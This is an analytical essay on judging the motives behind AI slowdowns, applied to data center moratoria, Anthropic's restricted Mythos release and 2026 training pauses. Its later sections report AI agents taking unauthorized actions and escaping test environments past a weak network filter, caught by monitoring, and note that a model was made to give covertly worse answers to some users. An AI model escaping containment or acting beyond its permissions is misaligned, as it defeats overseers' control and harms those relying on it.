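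These totals measure disrupted plans rather than lost compute. A delayed project may still open, and a developer may have proposed the same data center in several towns. A local vote against a project may not stop construction either. Fortune reported that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center and that building began weeks later. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) puts the capacity canceled in 2025 at 4.7 gigawatts or more, about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that analysts expect US data centers to need by 2035.

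### Bootleggers and Baptists

People with different motives often support the same rule. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) describes the best-known version of this. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had noticed that industries sometimes wanted costly regulation to continue. His example was the laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because customers would buy illegal liquor instead. The Baptists gave the laws a respectable public reason, and regulators liked them because they were easy to administer.

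The two groups don't have to cooperate or even like each other. Washington and Beijing have both kept Nvidia chips out of China, Washington to hold back Chinese AI and Beijing to promote Chinese chips. When David Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "regulatory capture", he was in effect calling them bootleggers, who would gain if safety rules kept out smaller rivals.

Data center opposition fits the account less well. The AI industry's political money supported data centers, even though the companies that already own them, the obvious candidates for bootleggers, could charge more if nobody built new ones. Ruddock reports that a network funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions on the midterms, and that one of its affiliates spent heavily in Ohio in support of data centers. Residents worried about bills and campaigners worried about extinction form a mixed coalition,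 but neither group is using the other as cover for profit.

Yandle's account also suggests that an analyst can look for hidden motives by finding provisions that only one group would want and seeing who tries to remove them. Bootleggers, for example, want the bars closed but would oppose a crackdown on illegal liquor.

### How to code a law's motive

Researchers who compare many laws assign each one a code for its motive. Doing this consistently takes six steps:

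1. Define the categories before reading the law. Here, "safety" means harm from what AI systems can do, wherever their chips are. Jobs, national security and local costs such as bills, water and noise are separate.
2. Divide the text into its stated findings, what it restricts, what officials must measure, and what would end the restriction. Give the findings the least weight, because they cost legislators nothing.
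3. Collect the sponsors' statements in order of date, including those from before they wrote the bill.
4. Read the hearings for who testified and what legislators asked them.
5. List the supporters, what each asked for, and whether they had campaigned on the subject before.
6. Study votes on amendments and legislators' explanations before looking at the final count.

In November the US Senate voted 73–25 to advance an energy bill that would make data center developers pay for the power and grid improvements they need. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) lists the 25 opponents. But the bill also aimed to speed up federal approvals for energy and infrastructure projects, so a senator could have voted no for that reason. Two people should code each law independently and record a mixed motive when the evidence is mixed.

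Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium is a good test. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passed several other protections. Its text and history give this evidence:

| Evidence | What it contains | Motives it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 16 items: six warn about jobs, six call for regulation or a pause, one mentions electricity | Safety and jobs |
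| Restriction | A ban on building or upgrading, whether for training or for serving customers | Any of them |
| Conditions for ending it | Federal review of AI products before release; shared economic gains and job protection; limits on bills and environmental harm; local consent; no subsidies; union jobs | Safety, jobs and local costs |
| Required reports | 11 items, including water, noise and wages, but nothing about the models | Local costs and jobs |
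| Export ban | No AI hardware for countries without comparable laws | Mainly concerns that cross borders, such as safety and jobs |
| Sponsors' statements | Jobs and children in 2025; "the safety of humanity" by March 2026 | Safety and jobs |

Sanders's first call for a moratorium, in December 2025, cited AI's unregulated growth and its effects on employment and children's development (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). Three months later, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) put safety first and said that the export ban would stop a race to build "an AI that destroys the planet". A coder who relied on news reports could miss the safety aim. For example, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) summarized the aims as protecting workers, consumers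 and the environment.

The fairest code is "mixed", with safety and jobs as the main aims and local costs slightly less important. The referral to the Senate Commerce Committee provides no further evidence of motive, so ranking these aims would require evidence from hearings and votes.

The reason for the bill's construction ban could change without any change to the law, because the ban ends only when every condition is met. If Congress created a federal review of AI products but did nothing about jobs, construction would still be frozen, but safety would no longer be the reason.

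### Were safety advocates needed?

A law with a safety clause can pass without the support of safety advocates. The margins on the November measures suggest that their support wasn't needed. If 77% of voters backed restrictions, people worried about AI risk changed the result only if they made up more than 27% of voters and would otherwise have voted against the restrictions. The 77% figure is an average, so this could be different for a close local vote. Ruddock reports that several Ohio measures passed with 70% or more.

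Advocates can also matter by collecting signatures, paying for advertising or making the subject respectable. Mahoney found that citizens, not officials, had started more than half of the measures. Fortune (2026) named Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth among the large groups involved in the opposition, and both were campaigning on the environment long before frontier AI became a concern. Safety groups may still have contributed, but anyone who claims they did should be able to name a town where those groups supplied the money, the organizers or the wording.

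The Sanders bill is a more promising case for them. Its findings quote the 2023 pause letter at length, which shows that the letter gave the sponsors an argument, but not that the argument won any support. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, listed nine cosponsors in June. Its summary of the bill's aims mentions "long-term economic and social stability" where the Senate announcement had "the future of humanity". Perhaps the sponsors thought that House members would respond better to economic arguments, but Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of "existential harm", and a press officer may just have preferred the new phrase.

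An amendment to remove the safety condition would provide better evidence. Safety advocates were necessary for the bill's passage if removing the condition made the bill lose enough supporters to fail, but not if the same members supported it either way. Drafts, private correspondence and interviews with the last few legislators to commit could show this earlier.

### If the data center isn't built, does the motive matter?

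Blocking a data center may not slow AI training, because the compute may be built elsewhere or might not have been used for training. Some people who want slower AI still consider the opponents' motives irrelevant, because a data center that is never built trains no models.

Companies can often build elsewhere. A developer facing a moratorium in New York can go to another state, and Chinese companies turned to data centers abroad when they couldn't buy the chips at home. Moving takes time and money, but chips may be the binding constraint, as TSMC's account of demand in October suggested. If so, chips meant for a canceled site can go to another that is ready, and total compute hardly falls.

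Sanders's bill is stricter because it covers the whole country, bans upgrades and restricts hardware exports, but companies could keep training on the compute they already had. For example, a company that uses 30% of its compute for research and training and the rest for customers could double the research and training share to 60% without new chips. The compute used for frontier training runs has doubled about every five months since 2020, so the company could keep up with that trend for about five months after the ban began. Customers would notice the ban first, through higher prices or slower service.

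The motive for a restriction also helps predict how it will end. Residents who object to their electricity bills may accept a data center that pays for its own power, as the Senate's energy bill would require, but that gives people who fear what the models can do no reason to accept it. A safety campaign that relies on local anger may therefore lose those residents' support as soon as companies agree to pay, and the delayed data centers would then open with no change in the safety of the models trained there.

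## Checking a company's stated reason: the limited release of Claude Mythos

Outsiders can study the drafts, hearings and votes behind a law, but for a company's decision they often have only an announcement, which its staff write with customers, investors and rivals in mind. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations. It said this was mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Critics suspected that the real reason was that Anthropic didn't have enough compute to serve everyone.

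### Process tracing

Process tracing means testing a causal claim about a single case by checking which traces each rival explanation should have left. Political scientists use it for events such as wars, which they can't repeat under different conditions. The value of a trace depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of finding the trace if the explanation is true, divided by the chance of finding it if the explanation is false:

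New odds = old odds × (chance of the trace if true ÷ chance of the trace if false)

A trace that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing, however striking it is.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four kinds of test according to how much a pass or a failure should change an analyst's mind. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether Company A, the invented company with the security problem, really delayed its training run because of the security report. The analyst starts out 50% confident, and the chances below are invented too:

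| Test | Trace | Chance if true | Chance if false | Confidence if found | Confidence if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The company had been hiring security staff | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | The security report is older than the decision | 0.95 | 0.5 | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | The chief executive wrote, "Rent out the chips until this is fixed" | 0.3 | 0.02 | 94% | 42% |
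| Doubly decisive | A complete scheduling log gives the security report as the reason | 0.95 | 0.02 | 98% | 5% |

Failing a hoop test rules out an explanation, but passing one adds little support. For example, if managers decided on the delay before anyone wrote the security report, the report can't have caused it. Finding a smoking gun nearly confirms an explanation, but most true explanations don't leave one, so its absence is only weak evidence against them. Doubly decisive evidence is rare outside court cases and official inquiries. For all four tests, the absence of a trace counts against an explanation only if the analyst looked where the trace would have been.

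The same arithmetic applies to a stated reason. Suppose companies that hold back a model for safety say so 90% of the time. If companies that hold one back because they are short of chips blame safety only 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 9, and an analyst who started at 50% should be 90% confident in the statement. If they blame safety 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5 and the analyst should be 60% confident. An announcement is stronger evidence when the company would have had little to gain by making it falsely.

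### The same-decision test

Showing that a motive was present doesn't show that it changed the decision. The US Supreme Court dealt with this problem in 1977 in *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle*. An Ohio school board had refused to renew teacher Fred Doyle's contract, citing his phone call to a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress and his obscene gestures at students. The Constitution protected the phone call but not the gestures.

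The Court first required Doyle to show that the phone call was a motivating factor in the decision. The board could still win by showing that it would probably have made the same decision without the call. Otherwise, a teacher who was about to lose a job for good reasons could keep it by phoning a radio station.

The same two questions apply to a company that says it held back for safety. The second is the but-for test, with the burden of proof already assigned. The Court put that burden on the school board, which knew the most about its own decision. A company that wants credit for restraint is in the same position, so it should have to show that it would have gone ahead without the safety concern. If the safety concern and a chip shortage were each enough to make it hold back, the company can't show this, even if its concern was sincere.

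The answer also depends on which decision is being explained. In April Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to everyone, and it restricted partners to using the model for cybersecurity. A compute shortage alone might explain the first decision, but it is a poor explanation of the second, because a company rationing compute has no obvious reason to care what its customers use it for.

### Why a company might give the wrong reason

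A shortage can look like bad planning, particularly to potential shareholders. Safety is a more flattering explanation, and it can also advertise the product. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become a new way to say "most powerful", and whether talk of danger was a cover story for a lack of compute.

Calling a model dangerous can also hurt the company that makes it, because the claim may frighten customers or persuade a government to restrict the model. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released a public version of Mythos, the US government imposed the export controls that led the company to suspend it. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* describes how cynics then asked why Anthropic had released the model if it was so dangerous, and why the company was fighting a government that was doing what Anthropic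 claimed to want. One possible answer is that Anthropic thought its new safeguards had dealt with the danger and the government disagreed.

Antitrust law gives companies a reason to hide a safety motive if they slow down together. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for slower development in an essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their central claim that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

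The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but not parallel conduct, in which rivals do the same thing without agreeing to. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers argued that regional phone companies must have agreed to stay out of each other's territories, since none of them had tried to enter. The Supreme Court ruled that the case could not go ahead, because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out and the subscribers had alleged too little to suggest an agreement.

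Four AI companies that each slowed down after their own models misbehaved would likewise be acting in parallel. If their executives promised one another to train more slowly, that would be an agreement, even if nobody wrote it down. Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, including conduct that would have hurt each company unless its rivals did the same. Supporters of pacing often argue that slowing down alone would do a company too much harm, and that argument could support such an inference. A good motive may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

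The subscribers still have to show more than public support for an essay. Musk's "Dario is right" endorsed an opinion, and Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators didn't limit what OpenAI could produce. Companies also have some protection when they jointly ask the government for a law, which was part of Amodei's proposal. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to edit announcements. An antitrust exemption looks unlikely to gain much expert support. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

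If fear of lawsuits meant that only 30% of companies that slow down for safety said so, instead of 90%, silence about safety would be very weak evidence against a safety motive. 70% of those companies would not mention safety, compared with 90% of companies short of chips. This problem matters less for Mythos, because Anthropic limited the model on its own, months before the lawsuit. If it misreported its reason in April, it was more likely trying to hide a shortage or advertise the model.

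### What Anthropic announced

On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software with Mythos Preview. Its members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, and about 50 organizations had access at first. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's developers don't yet know about.

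According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company decided against general release "largely" because of these abilities. Attackers could use them as easily as defenders could, so the company planned to give defenders a head start. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company as saying that before it released models this capable more widely, it had to develop safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to test them on a less dangerous model. Willison found the risks credible and the trade-off reasonable.

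The system card says that the decision to limit the release did not come from a requirement in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. If the policy had required Anthropic to withhold any model with these abilities, outsiders could have checked the decision against a rule that existed beforehand. Because Anthropic used its discretion, they have less to check it against.

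The safety explanation passes an important hoop test, because the concern appeared in Anthropic's plans before critics raised the question of compute, so the company didn't invent it in response to them. In late March Anthropic accidentally left almost 3,000 unpublished files on a public server. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, described a draft announcement among them that proposed giving cyber defenders early access. Anthropic had written the draft for publication, however, so it isn't a private record of what managers thought.

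The same leak contained the best evidence for the rival explanation. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported that the drafts called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said that Anthropic was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release". A company with enough compute that was worried only about hackers would have had less reason to write that. This evidence isn't quite conclusive, because a company may want a cheaper model even if it can offer the expensive one.

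### The argument that compute was short

OpenAI used Anthropic's compute shortage in its pitch to investors. In a memo sent the day after the Mythos announcement, it said that Anthropic was "operating on a meaningfully smaller curve" (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). The memo also cited the analyst Ben Thompson, who had suggested that limited compute might have affected the decision to restrict Mythos (Ghaffary, *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*).

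AI companies often measure compute by the electricity it needs. The table compares the memo's figures with later ones for Anthropic in Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*:

| Year | OpenAI, from its memo | Anthropic, as OpenAI estimated in April | Anthropic, as Parekh reported in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 1.4 GW |
| 2026 | Not given | 3–4 GW | 5 GW |
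| 2027 | Low double digits | 7–8 GW | 9.5 GW |

OpenAI's lead at the end of 2025 was modest, and its forecasts for Anthropic turned out too low. Demand is better evidence of a shortage. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and early April, from $9 billion to more than $30 billion. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's compute would grow by a factor of only 2.1 to 2.9 over the whole of 2026. Revenue can outgrow compute if prices rise or models become more efficient, but Ghaffary also reported that Anthropic had struggled at times to keep its services online.

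Thompson gave the fullest version of the argument in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. AI companies keep their chips running whether or not they release a new model, so serving one mainly means giving up whatever else those chips could have done. Anthropic was already short of compute for its existing models. Offering Mythos to everyone would have made service on those models worse, especially if people on fixed-price subscriptions could use it without limit. Limiting Mythos to big organizations that could pay well avoided this.

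Thompson also saw a commercial advantage in the limited release, unrelated to compute. Rivals can train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A model with only 50 or so approved users is much harder to copy. Yet Thompson did not call the safety explanation false, and he supported using Mythos to fix software before attackers could exploit it.

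OpenAI's memo adds little to Thompson's argument. OpenAI was trying to persuade investors that its own spending was wise, and it relied on Thompson for the link between compute and Mythos, so the memo is not independent evidence of that link.

### Anthropic's answer

*Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported in May that Anthropic had said it limited the release purely for safety. The system card uses the weaker word "largely", which leaves room for other reasons.

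Anthropic's most direct denial of a compute shortage concerned a small expansion of access to Mythos, not a general release. In late April the White House opposed a plan to give about 70 more organizations access. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that officials feared more users would leave too little compute for the government's own work with the model. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that "Compute is not a constraint". Anthropic may well have had enough compute for 120 organizations but not for millions of people. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that the company was considering raising money partly to run Mythos at scale, which suggests that compute did limit a wider release.

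The White House had not yet objected when Anthropic made its April decision, but by May government opposition was also helping to keep the model from some organizations that Anthropic wanted to admit.

Later evidence shows that any compute shortage was partly Anthropic's choice. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Anthropic could have served Mythos to more people by doing less research. But the share was low partly because Anthropic limited the release. A Mythos-class model was open to the public for only about three days of those six months. The filing therefore doesn't show how much compute a general release would have needed in April.

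### The June release

On 9 June, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model of this class for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted the release with the company's earlier position that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to approved users.

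In those nine weeks, the safeguards improved. 9to5Mac (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in late May that models this capable needed "stronger cyber safeguards" before general release, and that it was making swift progress on them. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), from the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that the resulting safeguards used classifiers to check each request. Those flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry got either a refusal or an answer from an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

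Some of the restrictions also protected Anthropic's business. The classifiers flagged attempts at distillation, and Anthropic at first had Fable 5 give worse answers to people building advanced AI without telling them. After an outcry, Anthropic began to notify them. An analyst who treats everything called a safeguard as evidence of concern about safety would therefore overcount safety-motivated restrictions.

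The price also fell by 60%. Partners paid $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced, while Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. Prices can fall faster than costs, but we would expect this drop if Anthropic had made the model cheaper to run, as it intended to do according to the leaked drafts.

Anthropic also found more compute. In the same week as Mythos, it announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, too late to help in June. The Colossus deal with xAI could help sooner. Anthropic probably made that deal after late April, since The Decoder's list of its new suppliers at that point included Amazon, Google and Broadcom but not xAI.

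Compute still seems to have been tight in June. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reported that most subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost only until 22 June, and would then need to pay with credits until Anthropic could make it a standard part of their plans. If Anthropic could release a model in June and ration it with credits, perhaps it could have done the same in April, which is some evidence for the safety explanation. However, the April model was much more expensive, and Anthropic had less compute then.

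The release date may also have had a commercial cause. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) pointed out that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. A popular new product would help the share sale, whatever the reason for the earlier delay.

### Three explanations, with numbers

Three explanations fit the April decision well enough to compare:

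- Safety was decisive: without the safety concern, Anthropic would have released the model to everyone in April.
- Compute was decisive: with enough compute, Anthropic would have released it in April despite the concern.
- Either was sufficient: the concern and the shortage would each have prevented a general release.

The table gives these explanations equal starting probabilities, then lists how likely each piece of evidence would be under each one. All the numbers are illustrative guesses.

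| Evidence | Safety decisive | Compute decisive | Either sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Leaked drafts said it would become more efficient before general release | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The June release had restrictive safeguards | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All three (multiplied) | 0.144 | 0.105 | 0.504 |
| Final probability | 19% | 14% | 67% |

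Each final probability is the multiplied figure divided by the sum of all three, 0.753. The calculation omits the public statements because Anthropic would probably have made them under any of the three explanations. It also omits the June price cut because, given the statement in the drafts that Anthropic was working on efficiency, a lower price was likely under all three. The safeguards get as much as 0.5 under "compute decisive" because a company that had given safety as its reason in April would have looked foolish releasing the model without safeguards in June.

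Different readers could reasonably choose other numbers:

| Change to the assumptions | Safety decisive | Compute decisive | Either sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 14% | 67% |
| The efficiency remark was a hope, not a condition (0.6 instead of 0.2 if safety was decisive) | 41% | 10% | 48% |
| The same, and the reader trusts Anthropic (starts at 60%, 20% and 20%) | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| The cybersecurity terms and safeguards were public relations (as likely if compute was decisive), and the reader is suspicious (starts at 20%, 60% and 20%) | 7% | 70% | 23% |

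Under the same-decision test, safety made the difference only in the first explanation, whose probability ranges from 7% to 68%. Adding the probabilities of the first and third explanations gives the chance that the safety concern would have been enough by itself. That chance is 30% for the suspicious reader and between 86% and 94% for the others. So, on the public evidence, most readers have good reason to think that Anthropic would have held Mythos back even with plenty of compute. Their view of whether it would have released the model without the safety concern depends heavily on how they interpret one remark in a leaked draft. Anthropic's own estimate of the compute that a general release would have needed in April would be much better evidence.

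The example leaves out the possibility that Anthropic would have released the model if it had had only one of the two problems. It also leaves out fear of distillation as a separate motive. Including these explanations would lower the probabilities of the others, perhaps by a lot, but none of the three pieces of evidence does much to test either new explanation.

### Did the limit slow development?

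Anthropic limited who could use Mythos, but nothing public suggests that this slowed its development of later models. Its staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that they used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, and also for research and model training. The only delay the system card describes is a 24-hour safety review before employees could use the model widely.

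The limited release may even have sped up Anthropic's research. Chips that would have served Mythos to the public were free for other work, and research was already getting most of the company's compute. Anthropic also lost sales that could have paid for more chips later. Amodei has said that withholding the model hurt the company commercially, but without a figure for the lost revenue, outsiders can't tell whether the freed chips or the lost sales affected research more.

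Rivals may have lost more, because those without access couldn't distil the model, and Glasswing's terms barred members such as Google and Microsoft from using it for their own AI research. It is unknown how much this slowed anyone, but the effect would have been largest for companies some way behind the frontier.

The limited release kept the top Epoch Capabilities Index score among publicly available models about two and a half points lower for only 16 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. This estimate assumes that Anthropic's own score for Mythos Preview is comparable with the public index.

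## The training pauses and delays of 2026

Restricting access to Mythos left Anthropic free to train its next models. Later in 2026, the two leading companies did interrupt training. OpenAI paused some of it in the summer and again in September. Anthropic paused some in the summer and in November delayed a pretraining run until January. The companies cited safety each time.

### What stopped and what carried on

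OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Its 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives the fullest account of its response. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let them resume case by case under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on its newest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned RL run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI had decided on 7 August might have "critical" cyber abilities.

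Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued during the pause. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies". OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, which a company that was only short of chips would have had no particular reason to do.

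Anthropic found similar problems after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Liu reports that Anthropic checked more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August, from its testing of Claude Mythos 5.

On 1 September Anthropic announced several pauses. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests of those models, and paused its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by then, but OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* noted that some high-risk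 environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring tools.

The table compares these pauses with the two that followed:

| | What stopped | What continued | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on models meant for release; the largest planned RL run; some research with code or internet tools | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks for the first; the largest run was still on hold on 18 August | The July incident and Astra's cyber abilities |
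| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber tests; its own tests, briefly; higher-risk RL environments | Lower-risk RL | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Unauthorized actions by its models |
| OpenAI, announced 25 September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its newest models | ChatGPT and the service for outside developers | Until it had more safeguards; it gave no date | An agent's escape from a test environment |
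| Anthropic, November to January | The start of pretraining for its next model | Other research, and sales of existing models | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment; no incident |

The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than its two-week pause did. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the monitored work. With a fixed number of chips, a fully monitored project would therefore get through about 17% less work (1 − 1/1.2), which over twelve weeks adds up to the loss from a two-week stop. The effect on OpenAI as a whole is smaller because the company doesn't monitor everything. But the overhead lasts as long as the monitoring does, and it wouldn't appear in a list of announced pauses.

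### Did the July letter cause the summer pauses?

Employees of the frontier companies published their "Pacing the Frontier" letter on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Five weeks later, both companies had announced pauses. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. An AI commentator who posts as Roon asked whether they were a "Pacing the frontier success story". A rival explanation is that the incidents led to both the letter and the pauses by alarming employees and managers alike.

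The order of events rules out the letter as the cause of OpenAI's first restrictions, which began immediately after the breach. Altman also attributed a pause in training to the breach, in remarks Axios reported on 30 July. But the letter could have influenced the two-week RL pause, since OpenAI has not said when that pause began, or the tighter rules for Astra, which came in August. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, so employees must have been circulating the letter earlier, and 28 July is slightly too late a date for this comparison.

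The activities the companies stopped relate much more closely to the incidents than to the letter. OpenAI restricted code execution and internet access, which matter when an agent might escape. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests after its models had reached the internet through a mistake in another organization's test setup. The letter was mainly about AI systems that automate AI research, and its signatories hadn't asked any company to stop training. A company responding to it might have limited how much its models helped with its own research, but neither company said it had done so.

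Comparing companies can't separate the effect of an incident from the effect of taking the letter seriously. Employees of at least four companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta, signed the letter, but when Anthropic announced its pause, it was only the second leading company to reveal one. The two companies that announced pauses had both disclosed escapes, but they had also both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

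Some of the people who could order a pause had signed the letter themselves, including Amodei, two other Anthropic cofounders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They may already have been willing to slow down when they signed, in which case their own concern, rather than the letter, caused the pauses.

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* credits the letter mainly to two organizations, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded Guidelight, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed more than "ad hoc decisions to slow down", even though he had every reason to claim the pauses as a success. Even Roon hoped that companies would act next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events", conceding that this time they acted only afterward.

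The incidents are therefore the better explanation, but not a complete one. OpenAI said that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach and gave Astra's abilities as a separate reason. Those abilities might have led to restrictions even if no agent had escaped. Anthropic had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, months before the letter. Nolan says that the incidents prompted the letter, but a week is a short time to write it and collect more than a thousand signatures at competing companies, so the organizers may have started earlier.

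The letter could still have affected how long the pauses lasted or how much the companies said about them. OpenAI used the word "pacing" in the title of its August statement, and Anthropic mentioned the letter when it announced its own pause. Without the letter, the companies might have made many of the same changes and described them as security maintenance.

### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI announced its second pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing the incidents on federal websites, but those incidents dated from the summer. According to 刘, OpenAI's statement described a more recent incident on 20 September, in which an agent in a closed test environment got around a weak network filter and reached a public chatbot. That incident probably did more to cause the pause than the summer ones, so an analyst who relied on the timing of the announcements would probably have misidentified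 the main cause.

OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the escape, which reached human reviewers three minutes later. The company had expanded its monitoring over the summer. If the expanded system caught the escape, the safety work from the first pause helped cause the second pause.

A compute shortage could also explain the pause. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Pausing research could have freed chips for customers. But OpenAI also said that it would not restart the affected training run and would begin a new one with more alignment work. A company short of chips has a strong reason not to discard a run it has already used compute on. The run would have been easier to abandon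 if it was going badly, though, and OpenAI hasn't published enough for outsiders to rule that out.

Fear of an immediate federal crackdown is a less likely cause, because Trump, as quoted by Condon, told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Commercial explanations of the September call

Two weeks before OpenAI's second pause, Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down, and critics soon suggested commercial motives. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation, argued that a slowdown could delay stricter laws, keep out smaller and Chinese competitors, let the companies recover some of their spending, and give them an excuse if their models stopped improving. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, thought that spending billions on a race for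 the biggest models might be a poor sales pitch. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that the call might be sincere but argued that extra time would also help the companies strategically.

The evidence is against the suggestion that the companies needed an excuse. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in mid-August that Anthropic already had a model more capable than Mythos 5. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new capability record by a wide margin.

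The argument about competitors is harder to test because it fits almost any situation. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* on 17 September that Anthropic was winning the race and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit it. Two days later, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), described investors' fears that Anthropic was losing ground. Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. A company might want a slowdown either to keep its lead or to catch up. If critics would see self-interest in both cases, Anthropic's position in the race can't be evidence for it.

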